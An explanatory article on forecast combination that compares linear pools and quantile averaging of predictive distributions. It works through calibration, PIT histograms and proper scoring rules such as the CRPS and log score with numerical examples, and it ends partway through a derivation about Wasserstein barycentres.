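# Combining whole predictive distributions: linear pools, quantile averages and the benchmark evidence still missing

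## What is a predictive distribution, and how is one judged?

A predictive distribution is a probability distribution over all possible values of a quantity not yet observed, such as next week's hospital admissions or next year's inflation rate. When several models or experts each supply one for the same quantity, people who act on the forecasts usually want a single distribution. Two ways to produce it are the linear pool, which averages the probabilities that the forecasts assign to each value, and the quantile average, which averages the values that they assign to each probability. The two methods generally produce different distributions from the same inputs. Deciding which is better requires a way to describe a distributional forecast and a way to measure how good it was.

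### From one number to a whole distribution

A point forecast is a single number, such as 8,500 hospital admissions for influenza next week. A manager deciding how many beds to keep free also needs to know how likely 10,000 admissions are, which a point forecast doesn't show. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) lists hospital planning, power grid balancing and flood preparation among the decisions that depend on the uncertainty around a prediction.

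A few quantiles give more information. The quantile at level p is the value that the outcome stays below with probability p. If the 10% quantile is 7,200 and the 90% quantile is 9,800, the forecaster gives a 10% chance of fewer than 7,200 admissions and a 10% chance of more than 9,800. Health agencies often publish such ranges. For example, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) put US admissions for the week ending February 28 at 4,100 to 24,000, drawing on up to 37 forecasts from 29 modelling groups. The range shows how uncertain the forecasters were, but not how the probability is distributed within it.

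A full distribution supplies the rest, and any of three functions can describe it. The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x), gives the probability that the outcome is at most x. The quantile function is the inverse of the CDF, so it takes a probability and returns a value. The density, f(x), is the slope of the CDF and is higher where outcomes are more likely. For a normal distribution with mean 8.5 and standard deviation 1, in thousands of admissions, the CDF at 10 is 0.933, which leaves a 6.7% chance of more than 10,000 admissions. The quantile function at 0.9 is 9.78. The density is 0.399 at the centre and 0.018 at 6.

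### The forms in which a distribution arrives

Forecasters deliver distributions in several forms. The most compact is a named family with its parameters, as in "normal, mean 8.5, standard deviation 1". A histogram gives a probability for each bin. Weather simulations and many Bayesian models produce random samples of a few dozen or a few thousand possible outcomes. Epidemic forecasters usually submit a list of quantiles. The form can vary even within one project. In *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, Schulz and Lerch (2022) used neural networks that forecast wind gusts as distribution parameters, a quantile function or a histogram.

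Some conversions are easy. Parameters determine the CDF, the density and every quantile. With samples, the share at or below x estimates the CDF at x, though only roughly when there are few samples. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, note that if the outcome and n samples all come independently from the same continuous distribution, the outcome is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. With nine samples, it therefore has a one in ten chance of falling below all of them, but the CDF estimated from those samples gives that event a probability of zero.

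A list of quantiles is harder to convert because it fixes the CDF at only a handful of points. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that infinitely many distributions pass through the same points, so anyone who wants a full CDF has to add assumptions. Analysts usually connect neighbouring quantiles with a straight line, which spreads the probability evenly between them, or with a smooth rising curve. They can't interpolate beyond the outermost quantiles, so they have to guess the shape of the tails. Analysts who assume a family of distributions need fewer quantiles. For example, two quantiles determine a normal distribution, whose standard deviation is the distance between them divided by the distance between the same two quantiles of the standard normal.

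The guess about the tails can matter a great deal. Suppose the list holds only the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, at 7,200, 8,500 and 9,800 admissions. A normal distribution through these points gives about a 3 in 10,000 chance of more than 12,000 admissions. Replacing the part above 9,800 with an exponential tail that extends 1,000 admissions further on average leaves the three quantiles unchanged but raises that chance to about 1 in 100. Averaging probabilities across forecasts that consist of quantiles requires the same guess, because it needs every forecast's CDF at every value.

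### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Vague forecasts can easily be calibrated, so statisticians also look at sharpness, which is how concentrated the distribution is, regardless of the outcome. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters aim for the sharpest distributions that remain calibrated, a principle that much later work adopted.

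Calibration comes in stronger and weaker versions. The strongest that Resin and colleagues consider is auto-calibration, which requires that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to check for real-valued outcomes, so in practice analysts rely on the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome. If the forecast is the normal distribution above and 10,000 people enter hospital, the PIT value is 0.933. Over many calibrated forecasts, a tenth of the PIT values fall between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so their histogram is flat.

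When the PIT histogram is not flat, its shape helps to diagnose what went wrong. If the distributions are too narrow (underdispersed, or overconfident), outcomes land in the tails too often and the histogram has a U shape. If they are too wide (overdispersed), too many outcomes land near the middle and the histogram has a hump. A slope indicates bias. Counts such as admissions need an adjustment, because their CDF rises in jumps and F(y) would not be uniform even for a perfect forecast. The analyst can instead draw the PIT value at random between the height of the CDF just below the outcome and its height at the outcome.

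A flat histogram is still weak evidence of a good forecast. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four imaginary forecasters competed:

- The ideal forecaster knew μ and issued the correct distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignored μ and always issued a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the long-run spread of outcomes.
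- The unfocused forecaster mixed the correct distribution in equal parts with a copy of it shifted one unit up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the researcher who devised the example, chose at random among three faulty distributions: one half a unit too high, one half a unit too low and one too wide.

All four PIT histograms were essentially flat, so an analyst could not have told the ideal forecaster from the other three by the histograms alone.

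### Scoring rules

A scoring rule compares a forecast with the outcome that followed and summarizes calibration and sharpness in one number. A usable rule must be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace this concern to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly.

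Some simple scoring rules reward false confidence. One example is a rule that sets the reward equal to the forecast density at the outcome. A forecaster who believes in a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but reports one with the same mean but standard deviation s, expects a reward of 1/√(2π(1 + s²)), which grows as s shrinks towards zero.

Taking the logarithm of the density cures the fault. The log score is

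LogS(F, y) = log f(y),

and higher is better. (Much of the literature puts a minus sign in front, so that lower is better.) Only the density at the outcome counts. Probability placed close by earns nothing, and the penalty has no limit: an outcome to which the forecaster gave almost no density can ruin an average over hundreds of good forecasts. The score also needs a density, which samples do not supply directly. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, warn that if an analyst smooths samples into a density and the outcome falls in the tail, the result may depend heavily on the amount of smoothing.

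The quantile score, or pinball loss, judges one quantile at a time. For a forecast q of the quantile at level p, it is

QS(q, y) = p (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − p)(q − y) if y < q,

and lower is better. With a 90% quantile of 9.8, an outcome of 10.8 costs 0.9 and an outcome of 8.8 costs 0.1. This lopsidedness makes the score proper. Raising q slightly adds a cost in proportion to 1 − p whenever the outcome lies below q, and saves in proportion to p whenever it lies above. The two effects balance exactly where the outcome has probability p of falling below q.

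The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole distribution without needing a density. Lower is again better, and the score has two equivalent formulas:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

In the integral, 1{y ≤ x} is a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, and the score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast CDF and that step over all values x. In the other formula, X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The term E|X − y| is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. If the score were this term alone, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median. Subtracting half the average distance between two draws removes that incentive. This formula is convenient when the forecast is a set of samples, because averages over the samples can replace the expectations. With samples of 7, 8 and 10 and an outcome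 of 9, the score is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3.

Twice the integral of the quantile score over all levels p also equals the CRPS. This allows the CRPS to be approximated for forecasts that consist of a few intervals or quantiles. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out that neither the log score nor the CRPS can be computed directly for such forecasts. The approximation is called the weighted interval score, and it is a weighted average over several intervals and the median. For a central interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is the width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, uses 11 intervals and describes the weighted interval score as the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

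For a normal forecast the CRPS is simple enough to compute by hand. Jordan and colleagues list the formula

CRPS = σ [ z (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the CDF and density of the standard normal. Take the forecast with mean 8.5 and standard deviation 1. If the outcome is 8.5, then z = 0, the first term vanishes, and the score is 2 × 0.3989 − 0.5642, or about 0.234. If the outcome is 6, then z = −2.5 and Φ(z) = 0.0062. The first term is 2.469, the second 0.035, and the score is about 1.940. The CRPS has the units of the outcome, so these are 234 and 1,940 admissions. For a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error, which would be 0 and 2,500. The spread of the distribution costs something when the centre is exactly right and earns back more than that when the centre is far off.

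The log scores for the same two outcomes are −0.92 and −4.04. If the outcome were 3.5, twice as far from the centre as 6, the CRPS would be 4.44 and the log score −13.42. For a normal forecast, the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the size of a large miss, while the log penalty grows roughly with its square. The result of a comparison that includes a few very surprising outcomes can therefore depend on which score the analyst chose.

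In the simulation both scores separated the forecasters whose PIT histograms looked alike. The log scores below follow the higher-is-better convention.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | −1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | −1.53 | 0.63 |
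| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 | 0.78 |

The two scores agree on the order here, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Only the ideal forecast is sure to come first under all of them. Instead of the raw average, studies often report a skill score, which is the percentage by which a method improves on a reference method. For example, a CRPS of 0.56 against a reference of 0.78 is a skill of 28%.

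### Why combine forecasts at all

No one has the ideal forecaster, and it is hard to know in advance which available one will come closest. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Forecast combinations* that merging forecasts tends to help, partly because different models capture different pieces of the relevant information and partly because some adapt faster than others when conditions change abruptly. For example, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only 6 of 23 models in the United States beat a simple baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second, while the combined forecast ranked second and then fifth.

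## What happens when probabilities are averaged?

The linear pool combines forecasts by averaging the probabilities that they give to the same event. If F₁, …, Fₙ are the CDFs of the component forecasts, and w₁, …, wₙ are weights that are never negative and sum to 1, the pool is

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x).

Averaging the densities with the same weights gives the same distribution, because a density is the slope of a CDF. If one forecast gives a 20% chance of more than 9,000 hospital admissions and another gives a 40% chance, averaging them with equal weights gives a 30% chance.

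Wang and colleagues trace the method to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone. Stone considered a group that has to make a joint decision and agrees on how desirable each result would be, but not on the probabilities. He proposed averaging the members' densities and taking the decision with the highest expected utility under the average. He called this rule the opinion pool and remarked that equal weights make it democratic. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters still publishes equally weighted averages of its respondents' histograms for inflation and GDP growth.

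### The pool as a mixture

The pool is also the distribution we get if we choose one component at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then draw a value from it. This is because the chance that the value is at most x is the weighted average of the Fᵢ(x). Statisticians call such a distribution a mixture. It would be the right forecast if one of the components were true and the weights gave the chance of each being the true one.

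The two-step experiment shows how to pool forecasts that consist of samples. The analyst combines all the draws and gives each of the m draws from component i a weight of wᵢ/m. Without these weights, a model that supplies 5,000 draws would far outweigh one that supplies 40.

Suppose two models forecast next week's hospital admissions in thousands. One forecast is N(7,1), a normal distribution with mean 7 and variance 1, and the other is N(10,1). Their equally weighted pool gives a 25% chance of more than 10,000 admissions, midway between the two forecasts' 0.1% and 50%. The pool's density has two humps, each about 0.20 high, near 7 and 10, and dips to 0.13 at 8.5. An equal mixture of two normals with the same standard deviation has two humps whenever their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

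The central 90% interval of the pool runs from about 5.72 to 11.28. The lower end is almost exactly the 10% quantile of N(7,1), because N(10,1) has practically no probability below that point and N(7,1) has half the weight in the pool, which leaves 5% in the lower tail. The interval is 5.56 wide, compared with 3.29 for each component.

Both components give a 13.6% chance of between 8,000 and 9,000 admissions, and so does the pool. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2024) lists this property, called unanimity, among the linear pool's attractions. It also lists an advantage for joint forecasts of several quantities, such as influenza and COVID-19 admissions. An analyst can pool the joint distributions and then read off the influenza forecast, or pool only the influenza forecasts. The linear pool is the only combination method that gives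 the same answer both ways.

### Where the extra variance comes from

Let μᵢ and σᵢ² be the mean and variance of component i. The mean of the pool is the weighted average of the means, μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ. The expected square of a draw from component i is σᵢ² + μᵢ², so the expected square of a draw from the pool is Σ wᵢ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²). Subtracting μ² gives the variance of the pool:

σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

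The first term is the average variance of the components. The second is their disagreement, the spread of their means around the weighted average.

In the example, the pool's mean is 8.5, the average variance is 1 and the disagreement is 1.5² = 2.25. The pool's variance is therefore 3.25, and more than two thirds of it comes from disagreement. If both models had forecast N(8.5,1), the pool would also have been N(8.5,1).

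Forecasters who combine point forecasts usually look for models that differ from one another, so that the errors cancel. Wang and colleagues point out that in a linear pool the same diversity widens the combined distribution, which can make the distributional forecast worse even as the point forecast improves.

### Why the pool never scores worse than the average component

Whatever the outcome turns out to be, the pool's score is at least as good as the weighted average of its components' scores. For the log score this follows from the shape of the logarithm. The logarithm is concave, meaning that the log of an average is never below the average of the logs, so at any outcome y

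log Σ wᵢfᵢ(y) ≥ Σ wᵢ log fᵢ(y).

For the CRPS there is an exact formula for the gain. Fix a value x and let s be the height of the step function there, which is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. Write Fᵢ − s as (Fᵢ − F) + (F − s), square it and take the weighted average over the components. The cross term contains Σ wᵢ(Fᵢ − F), which is zero because F is the weighted average of the Fᵢ. That leaves

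Σ wᵢ(Fᵢ − s)² = (F − s)² + Σ wᵢ(Fᵢ − F)².

Integrating over x turns the left side into the components' average CRPS and the first term on the right into the pool's CRPS. The gain from pooling is therefore

Σ wᵢ ∫ (Fᵢ(x) − F(x))² dx.

This quantity is never negative and does not depend on the outcome, so an analyst can calculate the gain before the outcome is known. With two equally weighted components, it equals ¼ ∫ (F₁ − F₂)² dx, which is 0.472 for N(7,1) and N(10,1).

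The table gives both scores for two possible outcomes. Lower is better for the CRPS and higher is better for the log score.

| Score | Outcome | N(7,1) | N(10,1) | Average of the two | Pool | Gain over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 8.5 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.522 | 0.472 |
| CRPS | 6 | 0.602 | 3.436 | 2.019 | 1.547 | 0.472 |
| Log score | 8.5 | −2.044 | −2.044 | −2.044 | −2.044 | 0 |
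| Log score | 6 | −1.419 | −8.919 | −5.169 | −2.112 | 3.057 |

Under the log score, the gain from averaging depends strongly on the outcome. If the outcome is 8.5, the two densities are equal, so averaging them changes nothing. If it is 6, the second model assigned it almost no density, and the pool avoids most of that model's penalty. The pool's density is at least wᵢ times the density of component i, so its log score is never more than log(1/wᵢ) below that component's. With two equal weights, this limit is about 0.69.

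The guarantee is relative to the components' average score, so the pool can still score worse than its best component. When the outcome is 6, N(7,1) alone scores far better than the pool. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, found the same with real forecasts after combining two joint forecasts of two US inflation measures, one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and one from a statistical model, a Bayesian vector autoregression. For the current quarter, the survey scored 1.10, the model 1.47 and their equal pool 1.19, where lower is better. The pool beat the average of 1.285 but scored worse than the survey. For forecasts one year ahead, the model did best with 1.67, followed by the pool with 1.70 and the survey with 1.83.

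### The same result for a whole family of scores

The CRPS identity is one case of a wider result about kernel scores. These scores have the form

S(F, y) = E L(X, y) − ½ E L(X, X′),

where X and X′ are independent draws from F and L measures how far apart two values are. (L has to satisfy a technical condition, negative definiteness, which makes the score proper.) If L is the absolute difference, the score is the CRPS. If L is the squared difference, the score is (y − μ)², the squared error of the forecast mean. The family also includes the Brier score for categories and the energy score, a version of the CRPS for several quantities at once, which Krüger used for the inflation forecasts. The log score is not a kernel score.

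Every kernel score has a divergence between two distributions, which is the expected extra loss from reporting one when outcomes follow the other. For the CRPS, the divergence between F and G is ∫ (F − G)² dx, and for squared error it is the squared difference between the means. Let D be the weighted average divergence between the components and their pool. Krüger proves that under every kernel score, the pool's score equals the components' average score minus D, whatever the outcome. Allen and colleagues had already shown that the pool never scores worse than that average under these scores, extending a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and colleagues for a few popular scores.

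D can also be computed by multiplying the divergence between each pair of components by both their weights and adding up the results. This makes it easier to judge whether a new model is worth including. A mediocre model can still improve an equally weighted pool if its forecasts differ enough from the others, and a good model that nearly duplicates an existing one adds little diversity.

Krüger's second result is that the linear pool is central, in the sense that no other distribution has a smaller weighted average divergence from the components when the outcome has finitely many possible values. In the example, the average divergence under the CRPS is 0.472 for the pool and 0.581 for N(8.5,1), a single normal halfway between the two components. This is a reason to regard the pool as a consensus of the forecasts, although the most central distribution need not be the most accurate.

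Under the log score, the best pool depends on the direction in which divergence is measured, because the divergence is not symmetric. If outcomes follow the components and the forecaster reports the combination, the linear pool again has the smallest average divergence. If these roles are swapped, the logarithmic pool has the smallest. It averages the logarithms of the densities and rescales the result.

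The third result is about entropy, the score a forecaster should expect if the reported distribution is correct. For squared error, the entropy is the variance. For the CRPS, it is half the average distance between two independent draws from the distribution, so it also grows with the spread. Krüger shows that the pool's entropy is the average entropy of the components plus D. For squared error, this is the variance formula above, with D as the disagreement. For the CRPS, the pool's entropy in the example is 0.564 + 0.472 = 1.036.

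In that example D makes up 46% of the pool's entropy, which is unusually high. In Krüger's current-quarter inflation forecasts the share averaged 7%. It rose to 46.6% in the last quarter of 2008 and 52.4% in the second quarter of 2020, when the survey forecasts of inflation were much lower than the statistical model's. At one year ahead the average share was 3% and the highest was 16%. Much of the time, the two forecasts were similar enough that pooling them changed little.

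### Why pooling calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

Pooling improves on the average score, but it does not preserve calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) prove this in *Combining predictive distributions* using the variance of the PIT. A calibrated forecast has uniform PIT values, so their variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. A smaller variance means the forecast is overdispersed, and a larger one means it is underdispersed.

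Let Y be the outcome and Zᵢ = Fᵢ(Y) the PIT value of component i. The PIT value of the pool is then

Z = F(Y) = Σ wᵢZᵢ,

which is simply the average of the components' PIT values. Its variance is the sum of wᵢwⱼ Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) over all pairs i and j, including i = j. If all the components are calibrated, every Zᵢ has variance 1/12 and no covariance can exceed 1/12. The products of the weights sum to 1, so the variance of Z is at most 1/12. With positive weights it reaches 1/12 only if the Zᵢ are perfectly correlated, and perfectly correlated uniform variables are identical. Unless the components' PIT values always coincide, the pool is therefore overdispersed.

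For example, the ideal and climatological forecasters from the earlier simulation, N(μ,1) and N(0,2), are both calibrated, and their PIT values have a correlation of 0.69. The PIT variance of their equal pool is (1 + 0.69)/24, or about 0.070. The pool's PIT histogram has a hump, although both components have flat ones.

Krüger reaches a matching conclusion using scores and also derives the size of the effect. He calls a forecast realistic if its average score equals its average entropy. For squared error, this means the stated variance matches the squared errors on average. If every component is realistic and the weights are fixed, the pool's entropy exceeds its actual score by twice the average D. Half of this gap arises because pooling widens the distribution, and half because it improves accuracy.

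One of Krüger's examples shows both parts. The outcome is the sum of three independent standard normal variables and noise whose variance is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Each of three forecasters sees a different one of the three variables, knows the noise variance and issues the correct distribution given that information. On average, a single forecaster's stated variance and squared error are both 3.5. The equal pool's variance averages 4.17, which is 0.67 higher, and the squared error of its mean averages 2.83, which is 0.67 lower, so the pool's variance exceeds its squared error by 1.33 on average.

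The pool still forecasts better than a single forecaster in this example, with an average CRPS of 0.96 against 1.05 in a simulation. Of all fixed weights, equal weights make the pool most underconfident, but they also give it the best expected CRPS. A forecaster who saw all three variables would score 0.68, so the pool leaves much of the available information unused.

In a preprint also titled *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) draw a stronger conclusion. If each forecaster makes perfect use of some body of information and the forecasts differ, a linear pool with positive weights can never be the correct distribution given all of those forecasts. They add that this matters less in practice because real forecasts are hardly ever ideal.

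The effect varied across currencies in Krüger's exchange-rate forecasts. For the US dollar's rate against each of four currencies, he pooled ten distributions built from windows of roughly one to ten years of past data. With equal weights, the pools were clearly underconfident for the Canadian dollar and the British pound, but not significantly so for the euro or the yen. There was no evidence of miscalibration in the inflation pools either. The theorems apply only when the components are calibrated or realistic, so these results do not contradict them.

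Changing the weights cannot always fix the problem. Gneiting and Ranjan show that a linear pool is always at least as dispersed as its least dispersed component. If outcomes follow N(0,1) and the components are N(0,2) and N(0,3), the pool is too wide whatever the weights, so a correction has to change the combination formula.

### When the extra width helps

The same widening helps when the component forecasts are too narrow. Before Gneiting and Ranjan, Hora (2004) proved in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* that linear combinations of well-calibrated experts are less well calibrated than the experts. He also showed, with an example and data from a large risk study, that an equally weighted pool of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than its members. In data from training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the number of experts rose from one to five or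 six, and only modestly after that. Gneiting and Ranjan think the widening helps explain why linear pools do well in practice, where component forecasts are often too narrow.

How much pooling helps depends on how strongly the experts' errors are correlated. Suppose two unbiased experts each state a variance of 1, but their squared errors average 2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the disagreement between their means adds 0.5 on average to the variance of an equal pool, bringing it to 1.5. The squared error of the pool's mean also averages 1.5, so the pool has the right variance even though both experts are overconfident. If the correlation is 0.9, the experts rarely disagree by much, and the pool is still overconfident, with an average variance of 1.1 and an average squared error of 1.9. If the errors are uncorrelated, the pool is underconfident, with an average variance of 2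 and an average squared error of 1.

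## What happens when quantiles are averaged instead?

The quantile average combines forecasts by averaging the values that they assign to the same probability. If Q₁, …, Qₙ are the quantile functions of the components, and the weights are again non-negative and sum to 1, the combined quantile function is

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p).

Each forecast's quantile function Qᵢ(p) never decreases as p increases, so their weighted average Q(p) doesn't either, and Q therefore describes a valid distribution. If one forecast's 90% quantile is 9,000 hospital admissions and another's is 11,000, the combined 90% quantile with equal weights is 10,000.

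Quantile averaging is convenient when forecasts arrive as lists of quantiles, because the analyst can average the lists entry by entry without guessing the tails. If the forecasts are sets of samples of equal size, the analyst sorts each set and averages the smallest draws, then the second smallest, and so on. Draws of 5, 7 and 9 from one model and 8, 10 and 15 from another give 6.5, 8.5 and 12.

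### Horizontal and vertical averaging

The CDFs of N(7,1) and N(10,1), plotted with admissions in thousands on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, are identical S-shaped curves three units apart. The linear pool averages the curves' heights at each number of admissions. At 10 thousand admissions the heights are 0.999 and 0.5, so the pool's CDF is about 0.75. The quantile average averages the curves' horizontal positions at each probability. At a probability of 0.9 the positions are 8.28 and 11.28, so the combined 90% quantile is 9.78. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, use this picture and call the methods vertical and horizontal averaging.

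The horizontal midpoints form the CDF of N(8.5,1), an S-curve with the same shape as the original two and halfway between them. The pool's curve is more spread out and climbs more slowly around 8.5 than on either side. The table compares the two combinations using the scores already calculated for the pool and N(8.5,1).

| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Variance | 3.25 | 1 |
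| Central 90% interval | 5.72 to 11.28 | 6.86 to 10.14 |
| Chance of more than 10,000 admissions | 25% | 6.7% |
| Chance of 8,000 to 9,000 admissions | 13.6% | 38.3% |
| CRPS if the outcome is 8.5 | 0.522 | 0.234 |
| CRPS if the outcome is 6 | 1.547 | 1.940 |
| Log score if the outcome is 8.5 | −2.04 | −0.92 |
| Log score if the outcome is 6 | −2.11 | −4.04 |

The quantile average has the better CRPS for outcomes between about 7.34 and 9.66, and the pool does better everywhere else. The quantile average also lacks the pool's unanimity, since both models assign the same probability to 8,000 to 9,000 admissions and the quantile average nearly triples it.

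### From rats in a maze to forecasts

Quantile averaging is also called Vincentization, after the psychologist Stella Burnham Vincent. In *The Function of the Vibrissae in the Behavior of the White Rat* (1912), a study of how rats use their whiskers, she wanted an average learning curve for rats in a maze. One rat might learn the maze in ten trials and another in forty, so averaging their errors trial by trial would mix the fast rat's nearly automatic runs with the slow rat's mistakes, and the result would resemble neither rat's record. To compare the rats at the same stage of learning instead of the same trial number, Vincent divided each rat's trials into the same number of groups, such as ten, and averaged the first groups of all the rats, then the second groups, and so on.

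In 1979 the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied a similar idea to reaction times. He sorted each person's times into equal-sized bins, took the mean of each bin and averaged these means across people. Sternberg (2023), in *Combining reaction-time distributions to conserve shape*, points out that psychologists use the name "Vincentizing" for both this method and quantile averaging, although the two differ. A bin mean is also a quantile, but its probability level depends on how the times are spread within the bin, so Ratcliff's method can average quantiles at different levels.

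Sternberg also tested both methods in simulations with samples of 30 to 200 reaction times. Neither recovered the shape of the underlying distribution as well as a simple alternative, which shifts and rescales the samples to a common centre and spread before pooling them. This is a reason for caution when estimating quantiles from small samples, but it matters less when forecasters state their quantiles directly.

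### The same mean and a smaller variance

You can draw a value from the quantile average by choosing a probability p uniformly between 0 and 1, putting the same p into every component's quantile function and averaging the results. The quantile average has mean Σ wᵢμᵢ, the same as the pool, so any difference in accuracy between the two methods comes from the spread and shape of the distributions.

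The variance follows from the same recipe. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so the quantile average has a standard deviation of at most Σ wᵢσᵢ. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so

variance of the quantile average ≤ (Σ wᵢσᵢ)² ≤ Σ wᵢσᵢ² ≤ variance of the pool.

The last step holds because disagreement between the models widens the pool but does not add to the variance of the quantile average. If the second model had forecast N(20,1) instead of N(10,1), the quantile average would be N(13.5,1), as narrow as before, while the pool's variance would rise to 43.25. A reader who saw only the quantile average could not tell that the models were 13,000 admissions apart.

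Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved the results for the mean and variance in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, along with similar inequalities for higher even moments. Krüger extends the comparison to entropy and shows that, under a convexity condition, the pool's entropy is at least as large as the quantile average's for any kernel score. He also constructs unusual cases in which the pool's entropy is smaller.

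Some forecasters choose the quantile average because disagreement between forecasts does not widen it. Kirkwood, Economou and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times*, combined forecasts of road surface temperature from several weather models. They had already calibrated each model's forecast, so mixing the densities would have made the result too wide. Fewer models were also available at longer horizons, and only one at the longest, where a mixture would have lost the extra variance from disagreement.

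### Shape and tails

A location-scale family is a set of distributions that differ only by a shift and a stretch, such as the normal distributions. If L is the quantile function of the standard member, every other member has a quantile function of the form μᵢ + σᵢL(p). Averaging these gives

Q(p) = Σ wᵢμᵢ + (Σ wᵢσᵢ) L(p),

so the result belongs to the same family, and the analyst only has to average the locations and the scales. Genest (1992), in *Vincentization Revisited*, characterized the method by this property. Among rules that apply one fixed formula to the components' quantiles at each level, only quantile averaging always preserves the shape.

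When the component distributions share a shape, their quantile average keeps it. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, regard this as an advantage or a drawback depending on why the components share that shape. If outcomes really are normally distributed, the combination should be normal too. If the modellers chose normal distributions only for convenience, the quantile average keeps an assumption that combining models might have relaxed.

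The tails also differ. Differentiating the formula for Q(p) shows that the density of the quantile average is a harmonic mean of the components' densities at the same level:

1/f(Q(p)) = Σ wᵢ / fᵢ(Qᵢ(p)).

Suppose two models give normal forecasts of admissions, both with a mean of 8,500 but with standard deviations of 1,000 and 2,000. Their quantile average is normal with a standard deviation of 1,500. Its variance is 2.25 million, close to the pool's 2.5 million, but it gives only a 3 in 100,000 chance of more than 14,500 admissions, compared with about 70 in 100,000 for the pool. Fakoor and colleagues prove a general result for two components with different tails. Far from the centre, the pool's density stays proportional to that of the thicker-tailed component. The quantile average's density becomes negligible by comparison, provided that the thicker-tailed density has a concave logarithm,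 as a normal density does.

### Why the CRPS is never worse than the components' average

Lichtendahl and colleagues did not examine the CRPS of the quantile average. Taylor and Meng later proved that it is never worse than the weighted average of the components' CRPS, whatever the outcome. The proof rests on the shape of the quantile score. As a function of the forecast quantile q, the score consists of two straight lines that meet at the outcome and form a V. This function is convex, so at every level p

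QS(Σ wᵢQᵢ(p), y) ≤ Σ wᵢ QS(Qᵢ(p), y).

Doubling both sides and integrating over all levels turns the quantile scores into the CRPS.

Averaging improves the score only at levels where the components' quantiles fall on both sides of the outcome, so that their errors partly cancel. If all the quantiles at a level are on the same side, their scores lie on the same straight arm of the V, and averaging them gains nothing.

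In the example, an outcome of 8.5 lies between the two models' quantiles at every level from 6.7% to 93.3%, and the quantile average improves on the models' average CRPS by 0.760. An outcome of 6 lies between their quantiles only at levels below about 16%, and the improvement shrinks to 0.079. The linear pool improves on the average CRPS by 0.472 in both cases.

The guarantee does not always hold for the log score. If there are exactly 8,500 admissions, the two models that both expect that number have log scores of −0.92 and −1.61, with admissions measured in thousands. The quantile average scores −1.32, which is worse than the average of the two models' scores, −1.27.

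### The distribution closest to the components

The quantile average also has a geometric meaning. Think of a distribution as a pile of sand along a line, and suppose that moving a grain costs the square of the distance it travels. The lowest total cost of reshaping one pile into another is the squared Wasserstein distance between them. On a line, the cheapest plan keeps the grains in order, so each quantile of one pile moves to the same quantile of the other:

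W²(F, G) = ∫ (F⁻¹(p) − G⁻¹(p))² dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

The Wasserstein barycentre is the distribution with the smallest weighted average squared Wasserstein distance to the components. At each level p, the weighted average of the components' quantiles is the number with the smallest weighted average squared distance to them. For distributions on a line, the barycentre is therefore the quantile average, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) shows.

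The smallest average squared distance turns out to be exactly the difference in variance between the linear pool and the quantile average. At each level,

Σ wᵢ(Qᵢ − Q)² = Σ wᵢQᵢ² − Q².

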